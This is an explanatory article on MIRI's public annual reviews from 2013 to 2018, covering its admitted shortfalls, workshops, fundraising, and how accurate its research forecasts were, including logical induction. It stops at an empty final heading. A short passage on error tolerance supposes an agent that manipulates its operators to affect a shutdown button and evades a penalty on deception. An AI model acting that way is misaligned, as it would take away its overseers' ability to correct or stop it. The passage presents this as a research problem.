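# MIRI's annual reviews: how an AI safety organisation assessed itself in public

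## What are MIRI's annual reviews, and why would a safety organisation publish them?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence, mostly through mathematics. It published a review of its work on its blog for each year from 2013 to 2018. The reviews cover research, hiring, outreach and money, and several compare the year's results with goals or predictions MIRI wrote down beforehand.

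Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology. For its first four years it was in effect just Yudkowsky doing early research. It began to grow in 2004, and by 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, such as the Singularity Summit (an annual conference) and the Sequences (Yudkowsky's long run of essays on reasoning). It sold the Summit in December 2012 and took its present name in January 2013. In the research post of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser, executive director since late 2011, wrote that the institute decided in early 2013 that it had done enough movement-building and could make technical research its main work. The first annual review therefore covers the first year of something close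 to a new organisation, which ended that year with five full-time staff, one of them a researcher.

Muehlhauser called the new work Friendly AI research. In MIRI's *2013 in review* (2014) he defined it as work on the technical sub-problems most relevant to designing "a stably self-improving artificial intelligence with humane values". Researchers usually tried to turn a philosophical puzzle into a mathematical problem, hoping that engineering would follow. One such problem concerns a program about to write its own successor. The program should approve the successor only if whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. But if both reason from the same axioms, the program would have to prove that its own proofs are always right. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, rules this out, because a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only when it can already prove P.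 MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle and spent much of 2013 on it.

Agent foundations is the later name, for MIRI's mathematical programme on how an idealised agent should reason and decide, and on what would justify trusting it. MIRI released the agenda around the turn of 2015. As MIRI (2016) explained in its review of 2015, the agenda has three parts:

- High reliability is the largest. It includes decision theory and "logical uncertainty", the question of what probabilities to give mathematical claims that one has not had time to work out. (Someone who cannot run a computation should still give "it outputs 3" and "it outputs 7" probabilities that add up to no more than one.) It also takes in "naturalized induction", which is learning by an agent that is itself part of the world it studies, and "Vingean reflection", where the Löbian obstacle belongs.
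- Error tolerance concerns agents that let their operators correct them.
- Value specification concerns how to get what people care about into a machine.

In 2017 the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant regrouped these problems under four new headings. He and his colleague Abram Demski later presented all four as aspects of one difficulty, "embedded agency", which is that nobody knows how to characterise good reasoning for an agent that is inside its own environment. MIRI graded its research under each heading, and the headings changed halfway through the series, so anyone comparing the reviews needs to account for the regrouping.

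### The series

| Year covered | Published | Author | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 20 December 2013 to 2 April 2014 | Luke Muehlhauser | Five posts: operations, outreach, strategic and expository research, Friendly AI research, fundraising |
| 2014 | 22 March 2015 | Luke Muehlhauser | One post, with reference to the mid-2014 strategic plan |
| 2015 | 29 July 2016 | Malo Bourgon | One post, with expected and actual research progress |
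| 2016 | 28 March 2017 | Malo Bourgon | One post, with predictions, grades and a list of unmet goals |
| 2017 | 28 November 2018 | Malo Bourgon | One post, with numerical grades for published research |
| 2018 | 31 May 2019 | Malo Bourgon | One post, with numerical grades and no new predictions |

Muehlhauser called the 2013 review personal and qualitative. MIRI's staff disagreed about a good deal, he explained, so he would usually be speaking for himself. The review had five parts, and he had planned a sixth on strategy for mid-2014. A year later he cut the review to a single post. He explained in MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) that 2013 had been an unusually complicated year and that the five-part version "took more effort to produce than it was worth". His fundraising figures for 2013 run from March 2013 to February 2014, because gifts from the winter fundraiser often arrived as late as February,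 while his figures for 2014 follow the calendar year. Adding the two totals therefore counts January and February 2014 twice.

Nate Soares, who had joined as a researcher in 2014, succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director in 2015. Malo Bourgon took over the reviews, and by the time he published his first one he was chief operating officer and second-in-command. Soares wrote about strategy in separate posts. A colleague's post, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), includes Soares's forecast, recorded on 21 March 2017, of how much progress MIRI would make on its published research by the end of that year. Garrabrant supplied the forecasts for 2018. Bourgon was therefore reporting on forecasts that other people had made, which gave his reports some independence, though not much, as they all worked for MIRI. Readers can also look up the 2017 forecasts in a separate, dated post.

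The reviews of 2014 and 2016 came out within three months of the year's end. The review of 2015 took seven months and the review of 2017 almost eleven. In MIRI (2018), Bourgon apologised for the second delay. His main reason was that a catalogue of the year's activities would have told readers much less before MIRI published its long explanation of its new research directions in late 2018. He planned to publish the next review in the first quarter of 2019, but MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) appeared on the last day of May, and he did not mention the missed date in it. His reason for the 2017 delay is fair, but it meant that people who gave that year, MIRI's best for fundraising up to then, waited until the following November for the annual account of what MIRI had done.

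MIRI seems not to have published a review of 2019. In the strategy category of its blog, the next post after the 2018 review dates from December 2020. The closest thing to a 2019 review is a fundraising appeal, in which MIRI (2019) credited donors with helping it double its alignment research team over two years and asked for another $1 million. The separate annual reviews had ended by the time Bourgon next looked back over a year. He combined that retrospective with plans in a post that MIRI (2020) announced as *2020 Updates and Strategy*.

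### Why review in public?

Charities have to report on their finances, but not on the quality of their research. American nonprofits file a yearly tax return, and once MIRI had raised more than $2 million in 2016, California law also required it to have an independent accountant audit its books, as Bourgon noted in MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017). Everything else in the reviews was voluntary.

Muehlhauser opened the series by asking what had worked, what hadn't, and what MIRI had learned. He made no formal case for asking these questions in public, but the posts contain most of the material for one. In the operations post of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, he described MIRI as an organisation with "hard-to-measure goals" and separated the variables it cared about from those that are easy to measure. He had plenty of data on the easy ones. In the outreach post of the same review, he reported that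 the new website drew 28,613 unique visitors a month, about double the traffic of the old one. The most-read piece of strategic research that year had some 15,500 page views. Muehlhauser conceded that these figures don't show whether anybody is closer to building a safe machine. For the strategic research, he relied instead on his own impressions, checked against a few conversations with people who already followed MIRI closely, and he pointed out that effects on other researchers usually take several years to appear.

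Even Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, found MIRI's work "especially difficult to evaluate". Before recommending a $500,000 grant in 2016, it set up a fairly extensive review of five papers and results, which an ordinary donor could not do.

In 2013 MIRI depended on such donors, plus a few very rich ones. According to figures in the fundraising post of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), it took in about $1.66 million over twelve months, none of it from grants. Roughly 94% came from individuals, counting their employers' matching gifts, and three men (Jed McCaleb, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn) gave more than half of the total. Muehlhauser also asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 how they had first come across MIRI. Of the 35 or so who answered, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on the blogs Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong, and about half said they were excited about the new technical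 focus and its results. Since long, argumentative blog posts had won over many of these donors, a long and fairly self-critical post was a sensible way to keep them. MIRI depended less on individuals by 2018, when Open Philanthropy provided $1.4 million of the $5.1 million it raised, but 637 contributors gave that year, and most of them had little besides MIRI's own word to go on.

The same facts give a reason for suspicion. Muehlhauser ended the 2013 series with a fundraising target of $1.7 million and an appeal for monthly donations, so he was assessing the year for readers he was about to ask for money. That gave him a reason to make the year look better than it was. It may also have given him a reason to be candid, if his readers would notice spin and punish it, as MIRI's donors plausibly would. I think we have to read a review to tell which way it leans, because the motive alone doesn't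 settle it.

### How other organisations review themselves

Before MIRI began its reviews, the charity evaluator GiveWell was already publishing a yearly self-evaluation as a series of blog posts. Muehlhauser knew GiveWell's work well. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had explained on Less Wrong in May 2012 why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute. MIRI interviewed Karnofsky about transparent research in 2013, and in February 2014 Muehlhauser left a friendly comment under GiveWell's review of the previous year. He may have modelled his own series on GiveWell's. This is a guess, but the two are closely alike, and both were planned as six posts.

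In that review of 2013, GiveWell reported strong growth and six new hires. It also admitted that its established work had taken more senior staff time than expected, and that it had not published updates often enough on the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity it had previously recommended. It recorded this second problem as a mistake in a standing public log of its shortcomings, which is useful because the error stays visible after the review is no longer on the front page.

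Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, went about it more systematically. In its review of 2015, Open Philanthropy (2016) took the goals from its earlier posts one at a time, with footnotes quoting the original wording, so that a reader could check that nobody had softened a target after the fact. It had beaten one goal, making two hires in US policy where it had aimed for one. It had given up another at mid-year, when it became clear that it lacked the advisers to set priorities in scientific research, and it acknowledged that some investigations had never reached publication. Then it set targets that anyone could check a year later, such as at least $10 million in recommended grants for each of three causes. (One of its newer employees was Muehlhauser, whom it had hired during 2015.)

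Most year-end posts by AI safety organisations differ from MIRI's reviews. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) listed ten achievements of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body he directs, including tests of more than 30 advanced models. He did not compare results with earlier goals or mention any misses or mistakes. The post from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was similar. It gave the year's highlights, including eight major reports, and asked for donations (IAPS, 2025). Its only remark about disappointed expectations was about the AI industry, where the promised "year of the agent" had brought mixed results.

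The 2024 editions from two research nonprofits follow the same pattern. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) covers papers, a textbook and lobbying, and closes with an appeal for money. It mentions a defeat, the veto of a California AI bill that the center's political arm had co-sponsored, but only in half a sentence that also lists the bill's supporters. *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024) lists twelve papers and two workshops and includes a donation button, but again mentions no earlier goals or mistakes.

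The difference is partly due to genre, because several of these are newsletters or letters to supporters. An organisation that leaves its failures out of one may still discuss them with its board or funders. Fundraising can't explain all of the difference either, since Beaumont's institute is part of the British government and has no donors. Unlike MIRI, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had a professional reason to assess their own projects, since they judge other people's for a living and it would look odd to exempt their own.

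The closest comparison is with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research group that ran a colloquium with MIRI in 2016. In its annual review for that year, FHI reported that it had grown by a third, raised £1.4 million in new pledges and appeared in the media around 2,500 times, and described its plans for 2017. It listed no goals it had missed. Bourgon's review of the same year lists three goals left over from mid-2015: a research team of about ten, one or two specialists in type theory, and public feedback on MIRI's agenda from independent researchers.

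## What did the reviews of 2013 and 2014 admit?

Muehlhauser made his sharpest criticism of himself in the first post of the series, published on 20 December 2013 during MIRI's winter fundraiser. The post covered operations and reported mostly good news. MIRI had moved to a larger office near the Berkeley campus, won an exemption from the annual cap on American H-1B work visas, and finally found payroll software that worked. Muehlhauser was less sure about a new website for volunteers, where more than 450 people had signed up but together did only about 25 hours of work a month.

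These improvements had taken up too much of Muehlhauser's time and that of his deputy, Louie Helm. Muehlhauser thought he could have given Bourgon more responsibility earlier, and he regretted running the on-site logistics of some workshops himself. With the executives so busy, MIRI had made little progress on measuring its results or on experiments to find out which of its methods worked. Muehlhauser had also set no deadlines for that work, partly because it felt too abstract to schedule and partly because everything else felt more urgent. He called these "poor reasons" and said he would delegate more, put metrics ahead of some ordinary projects, and set regular deadlines.

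This is a good model of a candid review because Muehlhauser traced a failure to particular decisions he had made and proposed remedies specific enough for a reader to ask about a year later.

The failure also mattered to people outside MIRI. In its strategy post of April 2013, MIRI (2013) had committed itself to "Lean Nonprofit principles", which meant testing ideas about how to produce research quickly and cheaply before hiring many researchers. In *Where I'm giving and why*, Wildeford (2013) wrote that he was saving most of his donations until he knew more, and that he wanted to see good monitoring and evaluation. He said MIRI's lean methods were one of the things that excited him. Muehlhauser, commenting as lukeprog, replied that MIRI hadn't "implemented much of those plans yet" and linked to the operations post. Wildeford was still a college student, so little money was at stake, but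 Muehlhauser had corrected a possible donor's flattering impression of MIRI.

### What became of the remedies

Seven weeks later, in his post on strategic and expository research (work on how AI is likely to develop, and explanations of that work), Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI still had no quantitative way to tell whether this research met its goals. As a first attempt, he suggested surveying some of the people MIRI hoped to influence. Seven weeks is too short a time for this to count as a broken promise. But he set no goal for metrics and did not mention the survey in MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), the promised sixth part of the review, and he did not return to the matter in the 2014 review.

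In that review Muehlhauser described the year mostly in counts, such as 14 technical papers and reports, 15 strategic analyses and 54 interviews. MIRI may have had better measures internally, since in late 2013 it was trying out a system of targets and indicators that Intel and Google use. In March 2015 he reported that operations now took a smaller fraction of staff time. He gave no figure, although MIRI had software for tracking staff hours.

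Another decision from the operations post looks worse in hindsight. Muehlhauser had written that he would not hire more full-time operations staff unless operations expanded significantly, because hiring is difficult and risky. By March 2015 he was reporting that the research programme had grown less than he had aimed for, mostly because MIRI had too few staff to start new recruiting efforts, and he was looking for more operations people. He did not connect this shortage with his earlier decision or mention that Helm had left. Robby Bensinger of MIRI had given Helm's departure as a reason for the shortage in an argument that the blog Slate Star Codex published in October 2014.

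### The workshops

In his post on Friendly AI research, Muehlhauser assessed two activities. One was writing and speaking about open problems so that other people could work on them. The other was running workshops, and MIRI held five in 2013.

| Workshop | Participants | Length | Subject and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 12, of whom 5 stayed throughout | 3 weeks | As many open problems as possible; three showed most of the progress |
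| July | 8 | 1 week | The Löbian obstacle and logical omniscience (the assumption that a reasoner already knows everything its beliefs imply); less progress per day than in April |
| September | 11 | 1 week | Decision theory; some progress on formalising one theory, and new toy problems |
| November (Oxford) | 11 | 1 week | Logical omniscience and agents that reason about themselves; results fed into December |
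| December | 13 | 1 week | The same topics; seven technical reports |

In "robust cooperation", one of the three problems that advanced in April, two programs play a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's source code. If each cooperates whenever it can prove that the other will, Löb's theorem (an obstacle elsewhere in MIRI's work) guarantees that both find the proof and cooperate.

Some people came more than once, so 35 different researchers filled the 55 places. MIRI started taking applications in June and had received 227 serious ones by the end of the year. It had processed 180 and judged 60 promising, and 23 of those 60 attended a workshop in 2013. About half of the 23 had had little or no contact with MIRI before, so the open call brought in roughly a dozen new people. First-time participants gave a median answer of 8.5 out of 10 when asked how happy they were to have come, though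 this is weak evidence about the quality of the mathematics.

MIRI had three goals for the workshops and problem descriptions, and Muehlhauser answered "yes" to each.

- **Finding people to hire.** He expected to hire two participants in the first half of 2014, and Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares duly joined in April. Soares is the better evidence for the method, since he had worked through textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses before he could take part. Fallenstein already knew the problems well.
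- **Exposing more researchers to the agenda.** The tutorials introduced about 35 people to problems they had not known well. Muehlhauser admitted that less independent work had followed than he had hoped, without saying how much he had hoped for.
- **Making progress on open problems.** Here he pointed to the year's papers and reports.

Muehlhauser could have judged the workshops more strictly. In its April 2013 strategy post, MIRI had forecast that the later ones would probably have four to eight participants and cost only about $5,000 each. Three of the four had more than eight participants, and Muehlhauser gave no costs. Those were an obvious thing to publish, because MIRI wanted to learn how to produce research cheaply.

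He did try to explain the lack of follow-up work. Nearly all the participants were under 30 and had published little. Fifteen had doctorates, and only three held a faculty post at assistant professor level or above. In February 2014 he therefore wanted more experienced people, who would know the related results and how to write a paper for peer review. By June he had changed the plan. Newcomers found it hard to contribute, he wrote in the mid-2014 plan, so MIRI would mostly invite "veterans", meaning people who had followed its research for a long time. They could start at once, but inviting them did less to spread the research beyond the people MIRI already knew.

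He also gave communication as an explanation. Perhaps the most common complaint he heard from the kind of top researchers MIRI wanted to work with was that its work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without more effort than they were willing to make. He cited his conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, then a computer science graduate student at Stanford, as an example.

In the summary that MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt does complain that much of Yudkowsky's writing isn't clear and concise. But he also says that he doesn't know how to convince AI researchers that decision theory is relevant, "because I don't think it's likely to be relevant". He had already disagreed on substance at a meeting with Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and others in October 2013. In the list of disagreements that MIRI (2014) released afterwards, he holds that logical approaches are unlikely to scale up to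 human-level AI. Clearer writing would not have answered either objection, so Muehlhauser had treated as a problem of style what was partly a dispute about whether MIRI was working on the right things. MIRI did publish both documents, though, and Muehlhauser directed readers to the Steinhardt conversation, where they could see the stronger criticism.

### One year against thirteen

The boldest claim in the research post is that MIRI made about as much progress in its public-facing research in 2013 as in all of 2000-2012, and may have made more. Muehlhauser introduced the claim with the word "subjectively". As evidence, he listed a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory, and three somewhat technical papers from the earlier period. For 2013 he listed five papers and the seven reports from the December workshop.

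When MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) announced the reports, it called them "brief". Muehlhauser left the adjective out in February. A year later he put it back in a footnote to the 2014 review, where he counted ten papers and reports for 2013 instead of twelve and noted that seven of them were "uncommonly short". He was by then comparing 2013 with 2014, and the concession made the newer year look better. (His count of 14 for 2014 includes a series of blog posts by Bensinger, which he described as semi-technical.)

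"The Procrastination Paradox", Yudkowsky's contribution to the seven short reports, still contains a real result. It describes an agent that has to press a button at some point, trusts its future self to do so, reasons the same way at every later moment, and never presses it. A better reason to discount the comparison is that some of the work was older than its publication date. A four-person workshop in November 2012 had produced the core result of one of the five papers, on how a system of logic can assign probabilities to statements about its own truth. Yudkowsky had worked out early versions of many of the other problems between 2003 and 2009. Muehlhauser acknowledged all this, and added that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone made far more progress in 2000-2012 than MIRI and its workshops did in 2013. The comparison plausibly describes how much MIRI published, but it is much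 weaker evidence that MIRI was discovering things faster.

In the argument on Slate Star Codex, an outside critic with a doctorate in physics, writing as su3su2u1, proposed judging MIRI by citations instead. If MIRI wanted AI researchers to take up its ideas, he argued, citations would show directly whether they had, and there were few. He also counted six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations on MIRI's website, and thought many physics students managed as much on their own by the end of a doctorate. MIRI's defenders replied that it had only recently turned to mathematics, that it was short of staff, and that its field hardly existed yet. These are good answers for papers a few months old, and a count of papers would have rewarded splitting results into smaller pieces. Still, Muehlhauser wanted to know whether exposure led to independent work, and he reported no citation counts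 for either year, though they were easy to collect and would have been a rough measure of it.

### Talks, networking and Harry Potter

The outreach post contains the bluntest verdicts. Muehlhauser divided outreach into direct efforts, which told people about MIRI's mission, and indirect ones, which taught them ideas that might later lead them to it. MIRI had given talks at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook and two smaller technology companies, to audiences he recalled as between 15 and 40 people. He had no specific evidence that any of these talks had helped, beyond keeping existing supporters in touch, and he took the lack of evidence as some sign that they hadn't. Talks at a gathering of effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can with their money or careers) did lead to some donations. Networking events where MIRI's staff talked about superintelligence seemed to have produced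 "negligible value".

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would, seemed to bring people to MIRI. When Muehlhauser saw someone do something useful for MIRI for the first time, he usually asked how they had got involved. The novel had become the most common answer, ahead of the Sequences. MIRI had also given out more than 2,500 paperbacks of the opening chapters, and he guessed from web traffic that 100 to 400 people a month went on to read the rest online.

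Muehlhauser warned in a footnote that better data were coming and might overturn his conclusions. Some appeared in the April fundraising post. Of the larger donors who answered MIRI's questions, only four had come through the novel, compared with 21 who had named Yudkowsky's blog posts. This finding and his earlier one can both be true, because large donors are a special group and many may have found MIRI before the novel was well known. But Muehlhauser did not compare the two findings, and in the 2014 review he called the novel "surprisingly effective" without giving any figures.

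Muehlhauser also left out the salary and research time that went into the novel. Yudkowsky stayed on MIRI's payroll while he took time off to write new chapters, and at the end of 2013 he was its only full-time researcher. In the research post, Muehlhauser insisted that researchers should spend nearly all their time on research, though a month earlier he had planned to give Yudkowsky more time for the novel. The novel may well have been worth it, as the research programme needed recruits, but Muehlhauser didn't weigh that benefit against the lost research time.

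### Two plans a year later

Muehlhauser was enthusiastic about interviews with experts. Each had taken a few hours of staff time, while a short analysis for the blog took 5 to 25 hours and a longer one up to 60. MIRI had published 16 interviews in the second half of 2013, and he intended to publish at least four a month in 2014. MIRI published 54 that year, or four and a half a month, but it had begun nearly all of them in 2013 or early 2014. Halfway through 2014, it gave interviews a lower priority because of "apparent diminishing returns".

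Muehlhauser's original assessment had contained a hint of this. He thought the interviews had built useful relationships but had changed his views only slightly, whether by testing MIRI's assumptions or by providing new information. The comparison of hours showed that interviews took little time, not that they were worth doing, and MIRI could meet its target of four a month without learning whether they were. MIRI deserves credit for stopping, though he did not explain how it had noticed the diminishing returns.

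In April 2014 Muehlhauser announced that MIRI aimed to raise $1.7 million between March 2014 and March 2015. He called this a "stretch" goal that MIRI might well miss, and said he would spend more of his own time on fundraising. In the 2014 review he reported contributions of $1,237,557, or 73% of the goal. But that total is for the calendar year, so it includes two months from before the fundraising year began and leaves out the last two.

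Muehlhauser conceded that the result "fell far short" of the original goal, but didn't repeat the figure of $1.7 million. He explained that "shortly" after setting the goal MIRI had decided to concentrate on recruiting, which he thought was the right choice. But on 11 June, ten weeks after the announcement, the mid-2014 plan still included the $1.7 million target and listed "Fundraise heavily" as one of its three top goals, alongside recruiting, so if MIRI did change course, it did so later than "shortly" suggests.

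Recruiting had also gone more slowly than he wanted. Two researchers joined in 2014, both of whom he had already been expecting in February, and the next, Patrick LaVictoire, arrived in March 2015. MIRI made more progress at the earlier stages of recruiting. It published a study guide and an overview of its technical agenda, and supported 14 local groups, called MIRIx, whose workshops had drawn around 85 people.

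### The price of five posts

Muehlhauser's last finding about 2013 was that the five-part review had not been worth the effort. He gave less support for this than for most of his other findings. He had estimated the hours spent on interviews and blog analyses, but not on the review, and he did not say what he had hoped to get from it or whether any reader had found it useful.

The single post that replaced it was still frank about shortfalls. Besides the missed goals for fundraising and research growth, Muehlhauser reported that the e-book of the Sequences, planned for 2014, had slipped to March 2015. He also compared each main area of work with earlier plans, which he had done less consistently the year before. But he often wrote only that output "aligns closely with our earlier goals", whereas the 2013 posts had set out goals, verdicts and reasons. He dropped the section on lessons learned.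 He also cut operations, the subject of his best self-criticism, to one paragraph, in which he reported substantial improvement, declined to go into detail, and offered to share what MIRI had learned with anyone who asked.

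## How accurate were MIRI's predictions about itself?

Muehlhauser usually compared a year's work with earlier plans in a sentence or two. Under Soares and Bourgon, MIRI made this comparison area by area. Soares predicted, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much progress the institute would make on each part of its research agenda, and Garrabrant took over the predictions in 2018. At the end of each year they rated the results on the same scale, where 1 meant "limited" progress, 2 "weak-to-modest", 3 "modest", 4 "modest-to-strong" and 5 "sizable".

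MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) explains what the numbers cover. Each rating is based on the most important result of the year, so one large result scores higher than many small ones. Finished work counts even if researchers haven't written it up, but not if MIRI doesn't expect to make it public soon. The same post has the scores for three years. In this table, the prediction comes first and the rating second.

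| Area | What MIRI wanted to know | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | How to give probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, and how to learn about a world that contains the learner | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 |
| Decision theory | Which action is best, when other agents may predict or copy one's reasoning | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Vingean reflection | How to trust a successor smarter than oneself | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 |
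| Error tolerance | How to build an agent that lets people correct it | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Value specification | How to get an agent to learn what people value | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 |

Eight of the 15 predictions were exactly right. The average error, ignoring direction, was 14/15 of a step, or about 0.93. On average, results were rated 4/15 of a step better than Soares had predicted. These averages are only a rough summary, because the scale ranks results without fixing how far apart the steps are. MIRI warned in 2017 that three "limited" scores are not equivalent to one "modest" score.

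An average miss of just under one step isn't hard to achieve. Someone who predicted a 3 for every area in every year would have missed by 1.13 on average. For 2016 and 2017, a rule that each area repeats its last score gives an average miss of 0.7, while Soares's was 1.0. He beat the rule twice, both times in 2017, by correctly predicting that logical uncertainty would fall from 5 to 2, which was an impressive call, and that value specification would fall from 2 to 1. But outside logical uncertainty, the rule's average miss over the two years was 0.5, against his 1.25. Three of his eight exact predictions were for decision theory, where forecast and rating stayed at 3 throughout.

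The ratings are also a rough measure of accuracy. MIRI never said beforehand what result would earn a 4 rather than a 3, and the people who made the predictions also graded them. The scale stops at 5, so logical uncertainty got the same rating for 2015 and 2016, although MIRI (2017) called the 2016 result its largest advance on that problem "by a significant margin". Each forecast also reduces a range of possible outcomes to one number. For naturalized induction in 2017, Soares thought small progress likely and a large insight possible but improbable, and he recorded a 2. One big miss could therefore be bad luck, but he published no probabilities that would let a reader tell.

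### Late forecasts

MIRI published most of these predictions too late for them to be much of a test. It first published Soares's expectations for 2015 in July 2016, alongside the results. He had noted in early 2016 how progress in 2015 compared with what he had expected, so the published expectations may be honest recollections rather than predictions recorded in advance.

MIRI (2016) published Soares's forecasts for 2016 on 5 August of that year, dating them only to "earlier in the year". One forecast was for "sizable" progress in logical uncertainty. Garrabrant had found the central idea of logical induction in February, and in the same post MIRI promised "a sizable new logical uncertainty result" once the write-up was finished. If Soares made the forecast after February, he already knew of the progress he was predicting.

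He said that from 2017 on he would publish his forecasts early in the year, and he did. The five for 2017 are therefore the only ones in the table that readers saw before most of the year had passed. Three were exact and two were too low.

### How logical induction upset a forecast

The two largest misses are both in Vingean reflection, the problem of how a program can trust a successor smarter than itself. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains the difficulty. A program can't check a smarter successor by working out everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. The program has to trust the successor's reasoning in general, and if both reason by formal proof, it runs into the Löbian obstacle.

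Soares predicted a score of 1 for 2016. He wrote that MIRI had seen no major theoretical breakthrough in the area since late 2012. He doubted that more easy progress was possible without advances in logical uncertainty or decision theory, and MIRI published such an advance soon afterwards.

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory can't do this, because it assumes that a reasoner already sees every consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, that fact follows from 1+1=2, as every mathematical truth does, so an ideal probabilistic reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1+1=2. But a person who hasn't computed the digit would sensibly give a 10% probability that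 it is a 7.

By the beginning of 2016 MIRI had algorithms for two halves of the problem. One kind respected logical relations between claims, and the other picked up statistical patterns, such as the apparent randomness of π's digits. The simple versions of the two seemed incompatible, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2016). Garrabrant's solution, which came to him on his walk to work, was to imagine a stock market:

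1. Each claim is a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the claim is the price at which it will buy or sell.
2. Traders look for mistakes in the prices. Suppose the reasoner prices "this program outputs 3" and "this program outputs 7" at 60 cents each. A trader can sell both for $1.20 and will never have to pay out more than $1.
3. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no trader with limited losses can make unlimited profits from it. (The traders may use any strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time, which roughly means reasonably fast.)
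4. To meet this condition, the algorithm combines the traders into one and uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to find suitable prices. On day n, the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars at those prices, so its gains never add up to more than $1.

The market also trades in claims about its own future prices. Suppose someone asks the reasoner how likely a claim φ is, given that it will later rate φ above 95%. It answers with at least 95%, even if it finds φ unlikely today. Very roughly,

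E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to nothing". This is a kind of trust in a later and better-informed version of oneself, and the reasoner gets it without having to prove that its future reasoning is sound. Paradoxes don't break it either. Faced with a sentence that amounts to "you will give this sentence a probability below 80%", it settles extremely close to 80%.

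Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes resources and doesn't choose which questions to work on, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. But it turned out to help with "tiling" problems, in which each agent in a chain has to approve the next, and MIRI gave Vingean reflection a 4 for the year.

Bourgon described this as a surprise, and it probably was. When MIRI (2016) took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum that October, Soares recalled saying a year earlier that he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of five big problems within five years. He now thought logical induction was serious progress on two of them, and perhaps three. Even so, his forecasts for 2016 were hard to reconcile. He believed that progress on Vingean reflection depended on progress in logical uncertainty, and he predicted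 sizable progress in logical uncertainty. His forecast of 1 for Vingean reflection made sense only if he expected the new tools to take more than a year to produce results there.

The same mistake is harder to excuse in 2017. Vingean reflection had just scored a 4, and in April MIRI credited most of the recent progress there to methods its researchers were still developing. Soares nevertheless predicted a 1, based on the hours he planned to put into each area and how easy he thought progress would be. The area scored another 4. MIRI reported "significant progress on the tiling problem" in its review of that year but did not name a particular tiling result, so readers can't easily judge whether the forecast was too low or the grade too high.

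### Error tolerance and the time spent on papers

Soares predicted modest progress on error tolerance for both 2015 and 2016, but MIRI fell short each year, making only limited progress. One toy problem in this area is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Adding a penalty for deceiving the operators doesn't solve the wider problem, because a clever agent would look for ways to manipulate them that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception.

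After the first shortfall, MIRI suggested that the problem might be less tractable than it had thought, or might have to wait for better theories of logical uncertainty. But it was more optimistic about the next year, partly because those theories were improving. It also started a second research programme under Jessica Taylor, on the assumption that advanced AI would resemble the machine learning systems of the day. The programme was to take up about half of MIRI's research effort and concentrate on error tolerance and value specification. Soares predicted a 3 for both, but they got a 1 and a 2.

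Bourgon gave two reasons in the review of 2016: the work was still very preliminary, and MIRI had spent less time on research in the second half of the year than it had planned, partly because it was busy writing up results and proposals. Soares had already named the writing as a problem in October, when someone on the forum asked about MIRI's biggest mistake of the past year. He thought that the machine learning agenda and "Logical Induction" had both been important to get right, but that MIRI could have written less and written it faster. Bourgon answered that he hadn't delegated enough, which had made the review of 2015 late. Muehlhauser had admitted much the same thing in 2013.

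Writing papers can explain only part of the shortfall, since MIRI's researchers still earned a 5 and a 4 in other areas during the same months. In 2017, when MIRI meant to write less, error tolerance rose only to a 2. By then Taylor's programme was winding down, its researchers had moved on to other projects, and MIRI had found the work "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas. Bourgon's first guess, in his mid-2016 review, was that the problem might be harder than MIRI had thought, and that looks like a better explanation than the time spent on papers.

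Soares's errors also suggest that his forecasts reflected MIRI's priorities more than its likely progress. In 2016 he forecast little progress in an area that MIRI had set aside and more in two that it had promoted, and he was wrong about all three. Garrabrant's forecasts for 2018 may also have reflected priorities, since MIRI described them partly as a guide to how it planned to divide its researchers' attention.

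### Fewer areas, smaller errors

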